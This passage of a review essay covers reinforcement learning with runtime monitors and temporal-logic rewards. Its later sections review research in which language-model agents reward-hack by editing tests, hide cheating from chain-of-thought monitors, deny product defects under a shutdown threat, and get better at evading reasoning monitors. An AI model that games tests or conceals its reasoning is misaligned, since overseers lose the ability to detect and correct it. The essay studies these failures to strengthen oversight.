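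The trained cart-pole policy briefly left the tube between seconds 10 and 12. Jagabathula and colleagues still count the run as a success, which is possible because staying inside the tube is sufficient but not necessary for satisfying the formula. The reward can therefore also penalise behaviour that the formula allows. They acknowledge that the method gives no hard safety guarantee and that even a short exit could mean a collision. Unlike Adalat and Belardinelli, they did not train agents with any other reward for comparison, so their case studies show that the method can work but not that it works better than a robustness score or a hand-written reward.

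## The case for giving the policy the monitor's output or memory

A policy may be unable to earn a reward that depends on earlier events in an episode if its input doesn't show whether those events have happened. Suppose a robot must visit room A and then room B, which are joined by a hallway. In the hallway, the robot should turn towards A if it hasn't been there yet and towards B if it has. A policy that takes only the robot's position as input has to treat both cases alike. If it always turns the same way, the robot never reaches one of the rooms.

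Acting at random helps only a little. If the robot starts in the hallway and each move takes it into a room or back out, the best route takes three moves. A policy that chooses between the rooms with equal probability takes seven on average, and no other policy based on position alone does better. Adding one input that shows whether the robot has visited A is enough for the policy to take the three-move route.

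Hidden history also disrupts learning. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli, 2025) describes an agent that must collect letters on a grid in a set order. Stepping onto C is progress if the agent has already collected A and B, and otherwise it fails the task. If the algorithm receives only the agent's position, the same step can have a good result in one episode and a bad one in the next, and nothing in the input explains the difference. The algorithm's value estimate drifts towards an average that is wrong in both cases.

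### The score and the monitor state

A developer can give the policy the monitor's score, as RLRom does, or the monitor state, which is the memory the monitor uses to calculate the score. The state can contain information that the score omits. For example, if the requirement is that the gap exceeded 10 metres at each of the last four readings, a window with margins of −1, 2, 2 and 2 scores −1, and so does a window with margins of 2, 2, 2 and −1. If the next margin is 2, the first window's score rises to 2 because the −1 drops out, while the second window still contains its −1 and still scores −1.

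A policy that also observes the current gap could tell these two windows apart, because their latest margins differ. But it could not distinguish −1, 2, 2, 2 from 2, 2, −1, 2, because both end in a margin of 2 and score −1. If the next margin is 2, the first score rises to 2 while the second stays at −1. If the score is also the reward, identical policy inputs then lead to different rewards.

The score doesn't include the age of the bad reading, which the monitor has to store to detect when that reading leaves the window. The monitor state and the next reading determine the next score and the next monitor state. The environment's state and the monitor state together therefore contain everything needed to predict future rewards, and the Markov property holds for a policy that receives both.

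For some requirements, the score is all the monitor needs to store. If the gap must exceed 10 metres from the start of the episode onwards, for example, the monitor stores only the lowest margin so far, which is also the score. A formula with a horizon of zero needs no memory, and its score adds no information to a complete observation. The score may still help a network learn, because the monitor has already computed, for example, whether any of the four cars ahead is too close. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues append scores for a similar reason, to help the value function account for important events.

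### Recent history and flags

The most direct remedy is to add recent states to the policy's input, as Aksaray and colleagues did in 2016. Venkataraman, Aksaray and Seiler (2020), in *Tractable Reinforcement Learning of Signal Temporal Logic Objectives*, calculate how large this makes the table in table-based Q-learning. If the environment has m states and the formula depends on the last τ of them, the table must cover m^τ histories. For a grid of 36 cells, that is about 1.7 million histories at τ = 4 and about 3.7 quadrillion at τ = 10. The input to a neural network grows only in proportion to τ, but the network has to learn which parts of the history matter.

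Venkataraman and colleagues replace the history with flags, one for each "eventually" or "always" inside the formula. In their example, a robot must visit regions A and B at least every three minutes during a ten-minute mission. With one reading per minute, each flag can be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. The flag for A jumps to 1 when the robot is in A and otherwise falls by a third per minute until it reaches 0, so it works as a countdown. A flag for "always" works the other way round: it rises by one step while the condition holds and drops to 0 when the condition fails. (The printed update rule swaps the minimum and the maximum, which would take the flags outside this range.)

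On the 36-cell grid, two flags with four values each give 576 combined states, and two flags with ten values each give 3,600. An "always" flag also separates the two windows that the score does not distinguish. The flag is back at 1 after margins of −1, 2, 2 and 2, but at 1/3 after margins of 2, 2, −1 and 2.

Flags record timing but not the margin by which a formula is satisfied or violated, so the monitor can give only pass-or-fail rewards. They also cover only STL formulas that apply an outer "always" or "eventually" to combinations of inner "always" and "eventually" formulas, with no "until" and no deeper nesting.

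Venkataraman and colleagues also state a guarantee for their reward, which they sum over all the windows in a mission. For the ten-minute mission, it says that the policy with the highest expected reward satisfies the formula with a probability within log(8)/β of the highest possible, where β is a setting of the reward. With β at 50, that gap is at most about 0.04. The guarantee seems to fail when outcomes are random. With eight windows, the reward ranks a policy that always fails exactly one window above a policy that passes all eight half the time and fails all eight otherwise, even though only the second policy ever satisfies the formula. The flags solve the memory problem but not the summing problem from the previous section.

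### Reward machines

A reward machine records which stage of a task the agent has reached. For the robot with two rooms, the machine has three states: A not yet visited, A visited, and finished. Events such as "the robot entered A" move the machine between states, and each transition can give a reward. The policy receives the machine's state and the environment's state, which together are enough to determine the reward.

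The machine's size depends on the number of stages, not on how long they last. A task with twenty sequential stages needs 21 states, even if every stage takes a thousand steps. Deadlines require more states because a finite-state machine has to count time by moving through them. A rule such as "return within 30 steps" adds about 30 states, and overlapping deadlines add many more.

Gómez Ruiz and colleagues keep their machines small by using STL formulas to trigger the transitions. In their driving task, one transition occurs when a car has stayed too close to another for ten steps in a row, so the machine doesn't need ten states to count them. But that memory is now in the formula's window, and the machine's state doesn't show whether the car has been too close for two steps or nine. They can also append the formula's score, but two windows with the same score can differ in how long the condition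 has held, as in the four-reading example. A policy for such a machine may therefore still lack part of the memory it needs.

### Automata with clocks

Bozkurt and colleagues handle deadlines with real-valued clocks, and their method covers all of STL. They translate the formula into an automaton whose locations represent stages, as in a reward machine. The automaton can split into copies, each with its own clock. In their example, an agent must reach a target region and then return within one time unit whenever it leaves. At each departure, the automaton splits into two copies. One keeps checking for later departures, and the other starts a clock for the return. The agent satisfies the formula only if every copy succeeds.

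The memory is a list with one entry per clock. Each entry holds the clock's value and a weight for each location, and all the weights in the list add up to 1. A split divides the weight equally between the copies. The reward at each step is the total weight in accepting locations multiplied by a constant, here 0.1.

In the worked example, the target region runs from position 3 to position 5. Bozkurt and colleagues treat readings near the boundary as uncertain, so position 3.1 counts as 60% inside and position 5.0 as 50% inside. The table covers four observations.

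| Position | Memory after the observation | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 1.0 checking for departures | 0.10 |
| 3.1 | 0.8 checking, 0.2 on a new clock | 0.08 |
| 5.0 | 0.6 checking, 0.1 on the first clock (now at 0.9), 0.1 returned in time, 0.2 on a second clock | 0.07 |
| 3.8 | 0.6 checking, 0.3 returned in time, 0.1 too late | 0.09 |

At the first observation, the policy takes an extra action declaring that the return rule applies from now on. The automaton accepts this action at any position. At 3.1, half of the 40% that counts as outside goes to a new clock. By the fourth observation that clock stands at 1.2, past the deadline, so the weight remaining on it is lost. The reward cannot return to 0.10 in this episode.

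Bozkurt and colleagues prove that a policy whose expected return reaches the maximum of 1 satisfies the formula with probability 1. No similar guarantee follows for a return slightly below 1. Under the splitting rule, an agent that clearly leaves the region once and comes back one reading too late loses the weight on the first clock, which is half the total, but it can keep earning the other half even though it has violated the formula.

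The memory isn't always small, either. Every running deadline may need its own entry, and because time is continuous, the number of entries has no general limit. Bozkurt and colleagues therefore cap the list at 50 entries and count the weight of any further entry as lost. For the five-location automaton in the example, a full list would hold 300 numbers. The longest history they compare against stores 500 past values of a single signal, so the list helps less by being shorter than by giving the policy information it would otherwise have to work out for itself.

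The experiments use five simulated environments, from cart-pole to a robotic hand. In each, a rescaled position signal has to rise above 3, later fall below −3, and always stay between −6 and 6. A harder version also requires the signal to return to between −2 and 2 within 30 steps of each visit to either target. The comparison agents received the last 5, 50 or 500 values of the signal, or used a recurrent network, which builds its own memory during training. Each method had five training runs of 400,000 steps, with tests on 100 episodes every 5,000 steps.

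On the easier task, agents with the automaton memory quickly reached a satisfaction rate of 1 and beat the other agents in every environment except Fetch, a robot-arm simulation where the others were competitive. On the harder task, the other agents' satisfaction rates fell sharply, while the agents with the automaton memory ended at or near the best possible rate. Bozkurt and colleagues also trained a version without the uncertain boundaries. It satisfied the formulas about as often but usually by smaller margins, so the uncertain boundaries seem to affect the margin more than the success rate.

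These results are good evidence for the method as a whole but weaker evidence for its memory. The agents with memory received rewards from the automaton, while the comparison agents received robustness scores as rewards. Because the agents differed in both memory and reward, the automaton's reward could account for part of the gain.

### Counts and stored values

An ordinary reward machine is also limited in how it can count. It can check for three As followed by three Bs, but not for an arbitrary number of As followed by the same number of Bs, because it would need a new state for every number. Donnelly and colleagues use the Runtime Monitoring Language (RML), which specifies sequences of events and can store values in variables. The monitor state is the part of the specification that still has to be met, together with the stored values. For example, after the agent reads the number 7 at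 A, the remaining task might be "B, then C, then D seven times".

Donnelly and colleagues tested this on a grid where A displays a number N from 1 to 10 and the agent must then visit B once, C once and D N times. The comparison agents used automata with counters, which the researchers had defined only for numbers up to 3, so these agents inevitably failed on every larger number. The RML agents learned the task for all ten numbers. For numbers up to 3, the RML agents learned faster than the basic counter agents but more slowly than counter agents that also learned from hypothetical experience.

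Even a short specification can give the monitor infinitely many states, and standard table-based algorithms are then no longer guaranteed to converge. With a table, what the agent learns with seven visits remaining also doesn't carry over to six. Giving a neural network the count as a number may help it generalise, but Donnelly and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't restore the convergence guarantee.

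### The remaining safety budget

If the requirement is a limit on a total, one number is enough. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, study tasks in which each step has a safety cost of zero or more and the total cost of an episode must not exceed a budget d. They append the remaining budget z to the observation and update it with

z₀ = d, zₜ₊₁ = (zₜ − lₜ) / γₗ

where lₜ is the safety cost at step t and γₗ is a discount factor for safety costs. If γₗ is below 1, later costs count for less, and the division allows for this by enlarging what remains. Sootla and colleagues set γₗ to 1 in their experiments, which makes the update a plain subtraction. With a budget of 10 and costs of 3, 2, 0 and 6, the remaining budget goes from 10 to 7, 5, 5 and −1. They also divide it by d, so the policy would receive 1, 0.7, 0.5, 0.5 and −0.1.

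Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration*, show why the policy needs this number with an example. Two paths lead through a hazardous area to a goal and cross on the way. Suppose the budget is 5, the first path uses 4 before the crossing and 1 after it, and the second uses 1 before and 4 after. Each path stays within the budget, but a robot that starts on the first and switches to the second uses 8. At the crossing, the robot's position alone doesn't show which path will keep it within the budget.

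The extra input does not make an agent avoid violations unless the objective also changes. In *Sauté RL*, the agent receives its normal task cost while the remaining budget is zero or more, and a large fixed cost on every step after the budget falls below zero. An infinite cost would rule out violations in theory, but the learning algorithm needs a finite one. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) also combines the accumulated cost with penalties. It argues that an exact running total makes it easier to trace a violation to the actions that caused it.

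On a pendulum task, three algorithms modified in this way stayed within the budget on every test trajectory, while rival methods that limit only the average cost exceeded the budget on some. In a harder set of navigation tasks, the modified agents also exceeded the budget on a few trajectories. Sootla and colleagues aim for safety with probability 1, but tests can't establish that. Even after 100 trajectories without a violation, the true failure rate could be up to about 3%.

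When the budget is an input, a developer can also change the requirement without retraining the policy. Sootla and colleagues trained policies with a budget of 60 and then started them with budgets of 40 and 80. The policies performed about as well as policies trained for those budgets, apart from some trajectories that broke the limit. Policies trained on random budgets between 5 and 100 kept to the limits more reliably.

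### Multipliers

Many constrained problems set limits on averages rather than on every episode. The usual approach adds each constraint to the reward with a weight, called a Lagrange multiplier, and adjusts the weights during training. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows that for some problems no fixed set of weights leads to the desired policy.

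Suppose a robot must spend at least 40% of its time in each of two rooms, and the reward is a weighted sum of the time spent in each. If the weights differ, the robot does best by staying in the room with the larger weight. If they are equal, it has no reason to leave whichever room it is in, and time spent in the doorway earns nothing. So no choice of weights makes the robot prefer to divide its time as required.

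Calvo-Fullana and colleagues add the multipliers to the state and keep updating them while the policy runs. In the example, a room's multiplier could rise by 0.4 on each step the robot spends elsewhere and fall by 0.6, to a minimum of zero, on each step it spends there. After five steps in the first room, the second room's multiplier has risen from 0 to 2. A policy that observes the multipliers can then move to the second room, and move back once the first room's multiplier is larger. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that this procedure samples its actions from an optimal policy. The constraint monitor has to keep running after training, because otherwise the multipliers would stop changing and the robot would stay where it is.

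In *Sauté RL*, Sootla and colleagues object that a multiplier is a less intuitive sign of danger than the remaining budget, and that an agent can track the accumulated cost directly. Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, raise a different problem, which concerns multipliers inside the reward. Each time the algorithm updates a multiplier, the reward changes and the value estimates have to follow. They put the accumulated violation z in the state instead and keep the reward function fixed:

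reward = task reward + Φ(z before the step) − Φ(z after the step)

The potential Φ is zero when there is no net violation, then rises slowly at first and linearly after that. With one choice of settings, Φ is 0.25, 1, 2 and 3 for violations of 1, 2, 3 and 4 units, so the agent's penalty is 0.25 for the first unit, 0.75 for the second and 1 for each later unit. The penalty for the same action depends on z, so the policy needs z as an input.

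This has the form of potential-based shaping, except that the final potential need not be zero. It remains as a penalty for the total violation, so it changes which policy is best. For problems with a finite number of states, Yu and colleagues prove bounds on the lost reward and the total violation that both grow roughly with the square root of the number of steps T. Earlier methods that were also fast to compute had bounds that grew with T^(2/3). At a million steps, ignoring constants, the newer bounds are about 1,000 and the earlier ones 10,000.

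The table compares the size and limits of each kind of memory.

| What the policy receives | How it grows | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Recent history | exponentially with the horizon in a table, proportionally in a network's input | long horizons |
| Flags | one input per inner "always" or "eventually" | part of STL, pass-or-fail rewards |
| Reward-machine state | one state per stage | deadlines and counts need many states |
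| Automaton locations with clocks | one entry per running deadline | a cap on the number of entries |
| Remaining RML specification | with the values stored, possibly without limit | no general guarantee of convergence |
| Remaining budget | one number per constraint | the requirement must be a limit on a total |
| Multipliers | one number per constraint | limits on averages only |

### Separating the input from the reward

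Gómez Ruiz and colleagues report the largest gains from a combined method, on a puzzle from the Minigrid library. An agent in a square room must pick up a key and then open a door. In the ordinary version, it receives a reward only for opening the door, with a higher reward for opening it sooner. In the monitored version, a reward machine also rewards the agent for picking up the key, and the policy receives the machine's state. Both versions used the same algorithm and settings, with five training runs per grid size.

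The table shows the mean reward on the original scale. A run that never opens the door scores 0, so we can work out from the published means and spreads how many of the five ordinary runs learned the task.

| Grid | Monitored version | Ordinary version | Ordinary runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6×6 | 0.949 | 0.176 | 1 of 5 |
| 7×7 | 0.972 | 0.972 | 5 of 5 |
| 8×8 | 0.963 | 0.767 | 4 of 5 |
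| 9×9 | 0.977 | 0.782 | 4 of 5 |
| 10×10 | 0.972 | 0.775 | 4 of 5 |
| 11×11 | 0.978 | 0.393 | 2 of 5 |
| 12×12 | 0.979 | 0.197 | 1 of 5 |

On the 12×12 grid, the monitored agents finished in 27 steps on average and the ordinary agents in 926, including failed runs. The monitored agents were clearly more reliable, since they solved the puzzle at every grid size. The size of the gap is less certain, because the ordinary agents did worst on the smallest grid. That is hard to explain by difficulty and suggests that chance had a large effect with only five runs.

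The experiment also can't show whether the input or the reward caused the gain. A reward for picking up the key would help any agent that rarely reaches the door by chance, even if its policy never received the machine's state. Separating the two effects would take four groups of agents: one with neither change, one with only the extra reward, one with only the extra input, and one with both.

Gómez Ruiz and colleagues come closer to a clean comparison in a cart-pole task, where the cart must go to region A and then stay in region B. Some agents settled near A, where they earned 2 per step, and never found the 10 per step in B. A second machine ended the episode if the cart stayed on A's side for too long. With this machine, all ten training runs reached a total reward of about 3,000, while some runs without it stayed around 800. The second machine remains in one state until it ends the episode,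 so its state gives the policy no extra information. The gain therefore probably came from ending bad episodes early and not from memory.

Donnelly and colleagues provide the most direct evidence for giving the policy the monitor state. On their grid with N fixed at 1, they compared three kinds of agent over 1,000 training episodes. The first received the monitor state and a reward for each stage completed. The second received the monitor state but a reward only for the monitor's verdicts. The third used RMLGym, an earlier system that also bases rewards on verdicts but hides the monitor state from the agent. Both kinds of agent with the monitor state learned to succeed every time, and those rewarded only for verdicts did so slightly sooner. The RMLGym agents did not learn the task reliably.

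Learning this task required the memory but not the extra rewards. The task is small, and the table-based algorithm has no built-in memory of earlier steps. A recurrent network might have recovered some of the missing history, though such networks did poorly on Bozkurt and colleagues' harder task.

In *Sauté RL*, Sootla and colleagues ran the complementary test, removing the budget input and the extra cost separately. On a task of balancing a double pendulum with a budget of 40, agents without the extra cost behaved much like agents trained with no safety method, even though they could observe the remaining budget. Agents with the extra cost but without the budget input stayed far below the limit and did much worse at the task. They avoided using the budget because they couldn't tell how much was left.

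On a simpler pendulum task, removing the budget input did little harm. Sootla and colleagues explain that every test episode started from nearly the same position, so the remaining budget at any given time was similar across episodes and the policy didn't need it as an input. They warn that this makes the effect of the input easy to overlook. A developer who tests a policy from only a few starting positions may wrongly conclude that it doesn't need the monitor's memory.

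## The case for keeping a monitor out of training

A developer who uses a monitor in training can no longer use that monitor to establish whether the trained agent meets the requirement. Suppose the monitor caught 95% of violations when first tested. That figure describes the violations the agent was committing at the time. Once flagged episodes earn less reward, training reinforces whatever behaviour avoids a flag. The agent may avoid flags by meeting the requirement or by violating it in ways the monitor misses, and the monitor's output is the same in both cases. Some developers therefore keep at least one monitor, called a held-out monitor, out of training and use it only to check the result.

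### What the argument assumes

A simple model of training shows when this problem arises. In the model, an agent fixes software and can cheat on the tests. Its first 1,000 episodes include 800 honest attempts and 200 cheats. The monitor flags 190 of the cheats, misses 10, and never flags an honest attempt. Honest attempts succeed half the time, so they earn 0.5 on average, while a cheat always earns 1. If the monitor's output is part of the reward, a flagged cheat earns 0 instead. In each round of training, every kind of episode becomes more or less common in proportion to its average reward.

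| Round | Cheating, monitor kept out | Cheating, monitor in the reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 33% | 2.4% |
| 3 | 67% | 9.1% |
| 5 | 89% | 29% |
| 7 | 97% | 62% |

After every round, the agent cheats less when the monitor is in the reward than when it is kept out. But from round 1 onwards, the monitor in the reward flags nothing, whether 2.4% or 62% of episodes are cheats. A monitor kept out of the reward still catches 95% of cheats. By round 5 it flags 84% of all episodes, so the developer knows the training has gone wrong.

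The result depends on three premises. First, the monitor must be imperfect, because if it had flagged all 200 cheats, none would have survived the first round. Second, there must be enough optimisation, because after only one round the agent is much better than it was at the start. Third, unflagged cheats must still earn more reward than honest attempts. If honest attempts always succeeded too, unflagged cheats would stay at 10 in 810, or 1.2%, however long training went on.

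The first premise can hold even if the monitor made no mistakes in testing, because training can produce cheats that the agent hadn't tried when the developer tested the monitor. The third premise can hold even without a task reward if the monitor returns a graded score, because the score is then a source of reward. For example, one of Singh and Saha's hopping robots violated its safety requirement although its only reward was an STL score.

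Hidden cheating can take over only if all three premises hold. But if they might hold, a clean reading from the monitor isn't reliable evidence that the agent is honest, because the developer can't tell from it whether they do. The penalty may well have improved the agent, particularly if honest work earns high reward, but the developer needs other evidence to find out.

### Event formulas and evaluation formulas

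In control tasks, Gómez Ruiz and colleagues use different formulas for training and testing. Event formulas trigger transitions in the reward machine. A transition occurs when the lower end of a formula's score interval rises to a threshold or the upper end falls to a threshold, so the machine changes state only when no continuation of the episode could change the result. Evaluation formulas measure the agent's performance over complete episodes and are not used in training.

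They justify this split by the Markov property, not by independence. The scores of evaluation formulas depend on a long history and give little information until the episode ends.

The split still provides an independent check. Suppose an event formula triggers a penalty when a car stays too close to another for ten steps in a row. An agent could learn to stay too close for nine steps, back off for one, and repeat. The event formula would never trigger the penalty, but a 100-step evaluation formula that requires a safe gap at every step would have a negative score.

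The case for independence is weaker here than for language models, because an STL score is exact. If the formula captures what the designer wants and the sensors are accurate, the first premise is false. The independence is also only partial. If the event and evaluation formulas use the same distance sensor or the same definition of "too close", an error in that sensor or definition affects both formulas.

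### A monitor of reasoning in the reward

The best-known evidence on language models comes from OpenAI. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, March 2025) tested a monitor first without including its output in the reward, and then with it included.

The first monitor was GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model, instructed to look for cheating. It monitored a more capable agent during reinforcement learning on coding tasks, where the agent had to make a set of software tests pass. The agent discovered two ways to avoid the tests, and both worked on nearly every task. A text search could identify both afterward, so Baker and colleagues could measure the monitor's recall, the share of these cheats it caught. GPT-4o caught 60% when it received only the agent's actions and outputs, and 95% when it also received the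 chain of thought.

False alarms were only slightly more common for the monitor with access to the reasoning. Of the episodes it flagged, 77% contained one of the two cheats, compared with 81% for the other monitor. Some of the remaining flags may have been correct, because the monitors looked for any kind of cheating and the text search covered only two kinds. The rate of cheating dropped quickly after the researchers fixed the bugs that made each cheat possible.

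In the second experiment, Baker and colleagues trained a less advanced model and left an easy way to cheat. The agent could edit the tests, although they had instructed it not to. They counted an episode as cheating if the agent's code passed every test but failed at least one after they undid its changes to the tests. They never used this check in the reward, so it served as a held-out monitor throughout.

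The baseline agent earned its reward just by passing the tests, and it cheated more and more as training went on. Halfway through, a GPT-4o monitor that read only the chain of thought caught almost every cheat. A second agent earned the reward only if it passed the tests and the monitor didn't flag its reasoning. This agent produced more honest solutions than the baseline and cheated less, but it still cheated at a significant rate, and the monitor's recall fell to near zero.

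As in the simple model above, there was less cheating, but hardly any of it was visible. However, the cheat was easy, and the monitor read only the reasoning. Baker and colleagues think more complex cheats may be harder to conceal, but they expect models to get better at concealing them.

The experiment also supports the main objection to keeping a monitor out of training, that doing so wastes a useful signal. Early in training, the agent with the monitor in its reward solved more tasks honestly than the baseline and cheated no more often. Baker and colleagues note that a developer with a general measure of cheating could stop training at that point and have a more capable and equally safe agent. They had a measure only because they had built the tasks around a cheat they knew about. Without such a measure, a developer can't tell when to stop. They suggest that it may be worth accepting a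 somewhat less capable or more expensive model to keep its reasoning informative, and they call this a monitorability tax.

A monitor kept out of training can still improve what users receive. In rejection sampling, the agent produces solutions until the monitor accepts one, and Baker and colleagues allowed up to 32 attempts. About a quarter of the way through training, accepted solutions from the agent trained against the monitor began to include many more cheats, while the baseline agent's rate stayed low. Rejection sampling required extra computing and left some tasks unanswered. Midway through training, the baseline agent often failed to produce an acceptable solution in 32 attempts.

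In the simple model, filtering and training against the monitor leave the same share of cheats, 29% after round 5, because training in that model can only select among existing cheats. In the real experiment, training did worse than filtering, which suggests that the reward led the agent to produce unflagged cheats it would otherwise rarely have produced.

### How far the effect spreads

Baker and colleagues worked on OpenAI's internal systems, so outsiders could not repeat the experiment directly. *When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows* reproduced the concealment on open models in two settings, a set of basic programming problems that the agent could solve honestly and a grid puzzle in which only cheating earned the reward. Probes that read the models' internal activations kept a high recall after the text monitor had failed. The reward came from the task and the text monitor, not the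 probes, so this is evidence for keeping a second monitor of a different kind out of the reward. It doesn't show that probes would keep working if they were part of the reward.

Keeping a reasoning monitor out of the reward may not be enough if the reward covers anything else the model writes. Researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on text puzzles and penalised it for using a certain word in its final answer. The word could also disappear from the chain of thought, which carried no penalty. They then gave the model puzzles that it could solve only by cheating and penalised a phrase that revealed the cheating. The phrase almost vanished from the reasoning, but the model cheated as successfully as before.

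The researchers also replaced the fixed phrase with a language-model judge that read only the model's visible explanations. Mentions of the cheat became less common in both the explanations and the reasoning. With this penalty, the model's success rate was 11 percentage points lower on average than without it. In a run four times as long, however, the model reached 87%, compared with an average of 83% in the shorter runs.

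This effect, called spillover, has two likely causes. The same network produces the reasoning and the answer, so an adjustment to one can change the other. The answer also depends on the preceding reasoning. Reasoning that looks harmless makes a harmless-looking answer more likely, so training reinforces both. Using separate models for the two parts sometimes prevented spillover, but the results varied a lot between runs.

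In 2026, another group tested whether concealment carries over to new tasks. They trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on multiple-choice questions with leaked hints and instructions to ignore them. They rewarded the models for following the hints, while a judge penalised any mention of doing so, either in the chain of thought or in a summary for the user. They trained on three of four question sets, then tested on the fourth and on medical questions in which the user states a false and dangerous belief.

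On the new questions, the models still chose the answers that the hints or the user favoured, while a monitor of the reasoning flagged almost nothing. This happened even when the penalty had applied only to the summary. But the published graphs show the clearest cases from four runs, and the effect was weaker or absent after the researchers rewrote the hints as ordinary prose. Training also directly rewarded the unwanted behaviour. The experiments therefore show that concealment can carry over, but they don't measure how often it does so in commercial training.

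Concealment can also arise when the reward doesn't include a monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports on a customer-support model whose training documents taught it to hide product defects. The documents then described a monitor of its reasoning and a threat to shut the model down. They contained no examples of concealed reasoning, yet the model's reasoning became harder to interpret. It denied the defect in 55.6% of the conversations where one existed, and the monitor caught only 39.5% of these cases.

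Another 700 steps of training, with an objective meant to make the reasoning easier to monitor, increased both the model's honesty about defects and the monitor's recall. In one version, the deception disappeared from this test. If this works more widely, a developer whose training has made a model's reasoning less useful as evidence may be able to reverse the damage. But the researchers could measure the damage because they knew which products were defective. A developer without such knowledge might not realise that the model needed repair.

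### Developers' present rules

OpenAI says on its alignment blog that it aims to avoid strong optimisation pressure directly on chains of thought. In the system cards, or safety reports, for its future frontier reasoning models, it also plans to report how well monitors can use a model's reasoning.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any reinforcement-learning run on a frontier model. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines include a rule that automated graders should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning. They also recommend adjusting graders to penalise models that exploit their test environments and running a live monitor that can pause training.

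These guidelines still allow some monitors to contribute to the reward. Graders may penalise what a model does, while its reasoning remains available as separate evidence. This arrangement is vulnerable to spillover, because a grader that reads only actions and answers may still affect the reasoning.

Developers have also broken this rule by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* examines a case at OpenAI, where graders had access to the chain of thought during the training of several recent models. The affected grader scored 1.5% of trajectories for one of these models, GPT-5.4 Thinking. Redwood's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes several similar errors at Anthropic. One of them affected Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, exposing about 8%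 of chains of thought to the reward function, and went unnoticed for a long time.

OpenAI investigated its own case and found no measurable effect of the reasoning on the graders' scores. The models' results on a test of monitorability also stayed fairly constant. Redwood Research, a safety research organisation that reviewed the work before publication, mostly agrees with OpenAI that serious damage is unlikely. Its reviewer estimates that the evidence removes 80% of the extra concern the accident raised about deploying the models.

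The remaining concern is that training might suppress rare statements. Suppose a model mentions power-seeking goals in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, and the grader penalizes only those. It would then penalize 15 in every million trajectories (the review gives a figure ten times higher), too few to change an overall monitorability score. But frontier training is so large that even these few penalties might teach the model to stop mentioning such goals.

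OpenAI also ran experiments with varying amounts of training on the reasoning and found no change in the properties it measured. All but one of these experiments involved more affected samples than any of the released models. This is good evidence that the accidents were too small to change those properties, but Redwood Research points out that other properties may be more sensitive. Redwood also thinks spillover could plausibly matter more than these accidents, and warns against focusing too narrowly on whether graders see the reasoning.

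A monitor can become less effective even if it is kept out of training. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading reasoning monitors in some tests. The finding doesn't show whether the cause is training on the reasoning, spillover or greater general ability. Whatever the cause, a developer can't assume that a monitor's recall on one model will hold for the next.

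### Selection by people who read the monitor

Even if a monitor's output never enters the reward, people can act on it in ways that affect training. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* says that the company tracks signs of misalignment during reinforcement learning and uses them to help decide whether to continue or modify training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that the company evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next.

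Such decisions also favour agents that the monitor does not flag. Baker and colleagues recognise this in their own work, where they fixed the bugs behind the cheats that their monitor flagged, but training could still reinforce any cheats that it missed. They describe this pressure as very slight and had found no evidence that it caused concealment.

The benefit of keeping a monitor out of training depends on what the developer does when the monitor flags an agent. Suppose 30% of training runs produce an agent that violates the requirement, and the monitor flags 80% of those agents and no others. If the first agent passes, it has a 6 in 76 chance of violating the requirement, or about 8%. The risk is the same if the developer discards each flagged agent and starts a fresh run until one passes, however many attempts that takes. The new runs don't depend on the earlier readings, so the monitor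 still catches 80% of the agents that violate the requirement.

If the developer instead changes the reward or the environment after each flag, later agents may violate the requirement in different ways, and the 80% figure may no longer hold. The same can happen in control if a designer keeps rewriting the event formulas until the agent passes the evaluation formulas. Using graded scores to choose the best of many checkpoints (saved copies of the agent from different points in training) is also a problem if the scores are noisy. The highest score is then probably due in part to luck, so the chosen checkpoint will tend to be worse than its score suggests.

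These choices still put much less pressure on the agent than a reward does. Picking one of eight checkpoints passes at most three bits from the monitor into the final agent, whereas a monitor in the reward can influence training after every episode. A developer can reduce the remaining risk by using one monitor to guide decisions during training and saving another for a single final test. But if a failure on that test leads to more changes and a retest, the second monitor is also being used for selection.

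## Whether rewarding the score changes behaviour or only the score

When a developer adds a monitor's score to the reward, the score usually improves, whether or not the behaviour does. A useful experiment therefore also measures the behaviour in another way, such as with a second formula or hidden software tests. Such experiments on control tasks and language models have had mixed results.

### A reward that the agent never finds

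An agent can behave badly even if its reward is right. In Gómez Ruiz and colleagues' cart-pole task, an agent earns 1 per step at first, 2 after reaching region A on the left, and 10 while in region B on the right. Some agents settled near A and never found the higher reward in B. An episode lasts at most 500 steps, so an agent that stays near A can earn at most 1,000, about a third of what agents earned by reaching B.

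The reward therefore ranks the two behaviours correctly, and discounting doesn't reverse the order. Suppose a cart at A has 400 steps left, needs 100 of them to reach B, and keeps earning 2 per step on the way. With a discount factor of 0.99, the discounted return is about 475 for the trip and about 196 for staying near A.

But the agent can learn this only by reaching B, which requires crossing a full unit of track and braking while keeping the pole upright. An untrained agent will probably drop the pole first. If it has never earned 10 per step, it has no experience to show that B is better than A, so the problem is a failure of exploration rather than a flaw in the stated reward.

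Gómez Ruiz and colleagues solved it by ending the episode when the cart was stuck. Under their formula, the cart is stuck if it stays left of the centre for 300 steps in a row, starting between steps 100 and 200. The episode can't end this way before step 400, so an agent that sits near A loses at most the last 100 steps, worth 200, and one that moves to B early enough loses nothing. The best policy therefore stays the same, but the agent learned to reach B in every training run.

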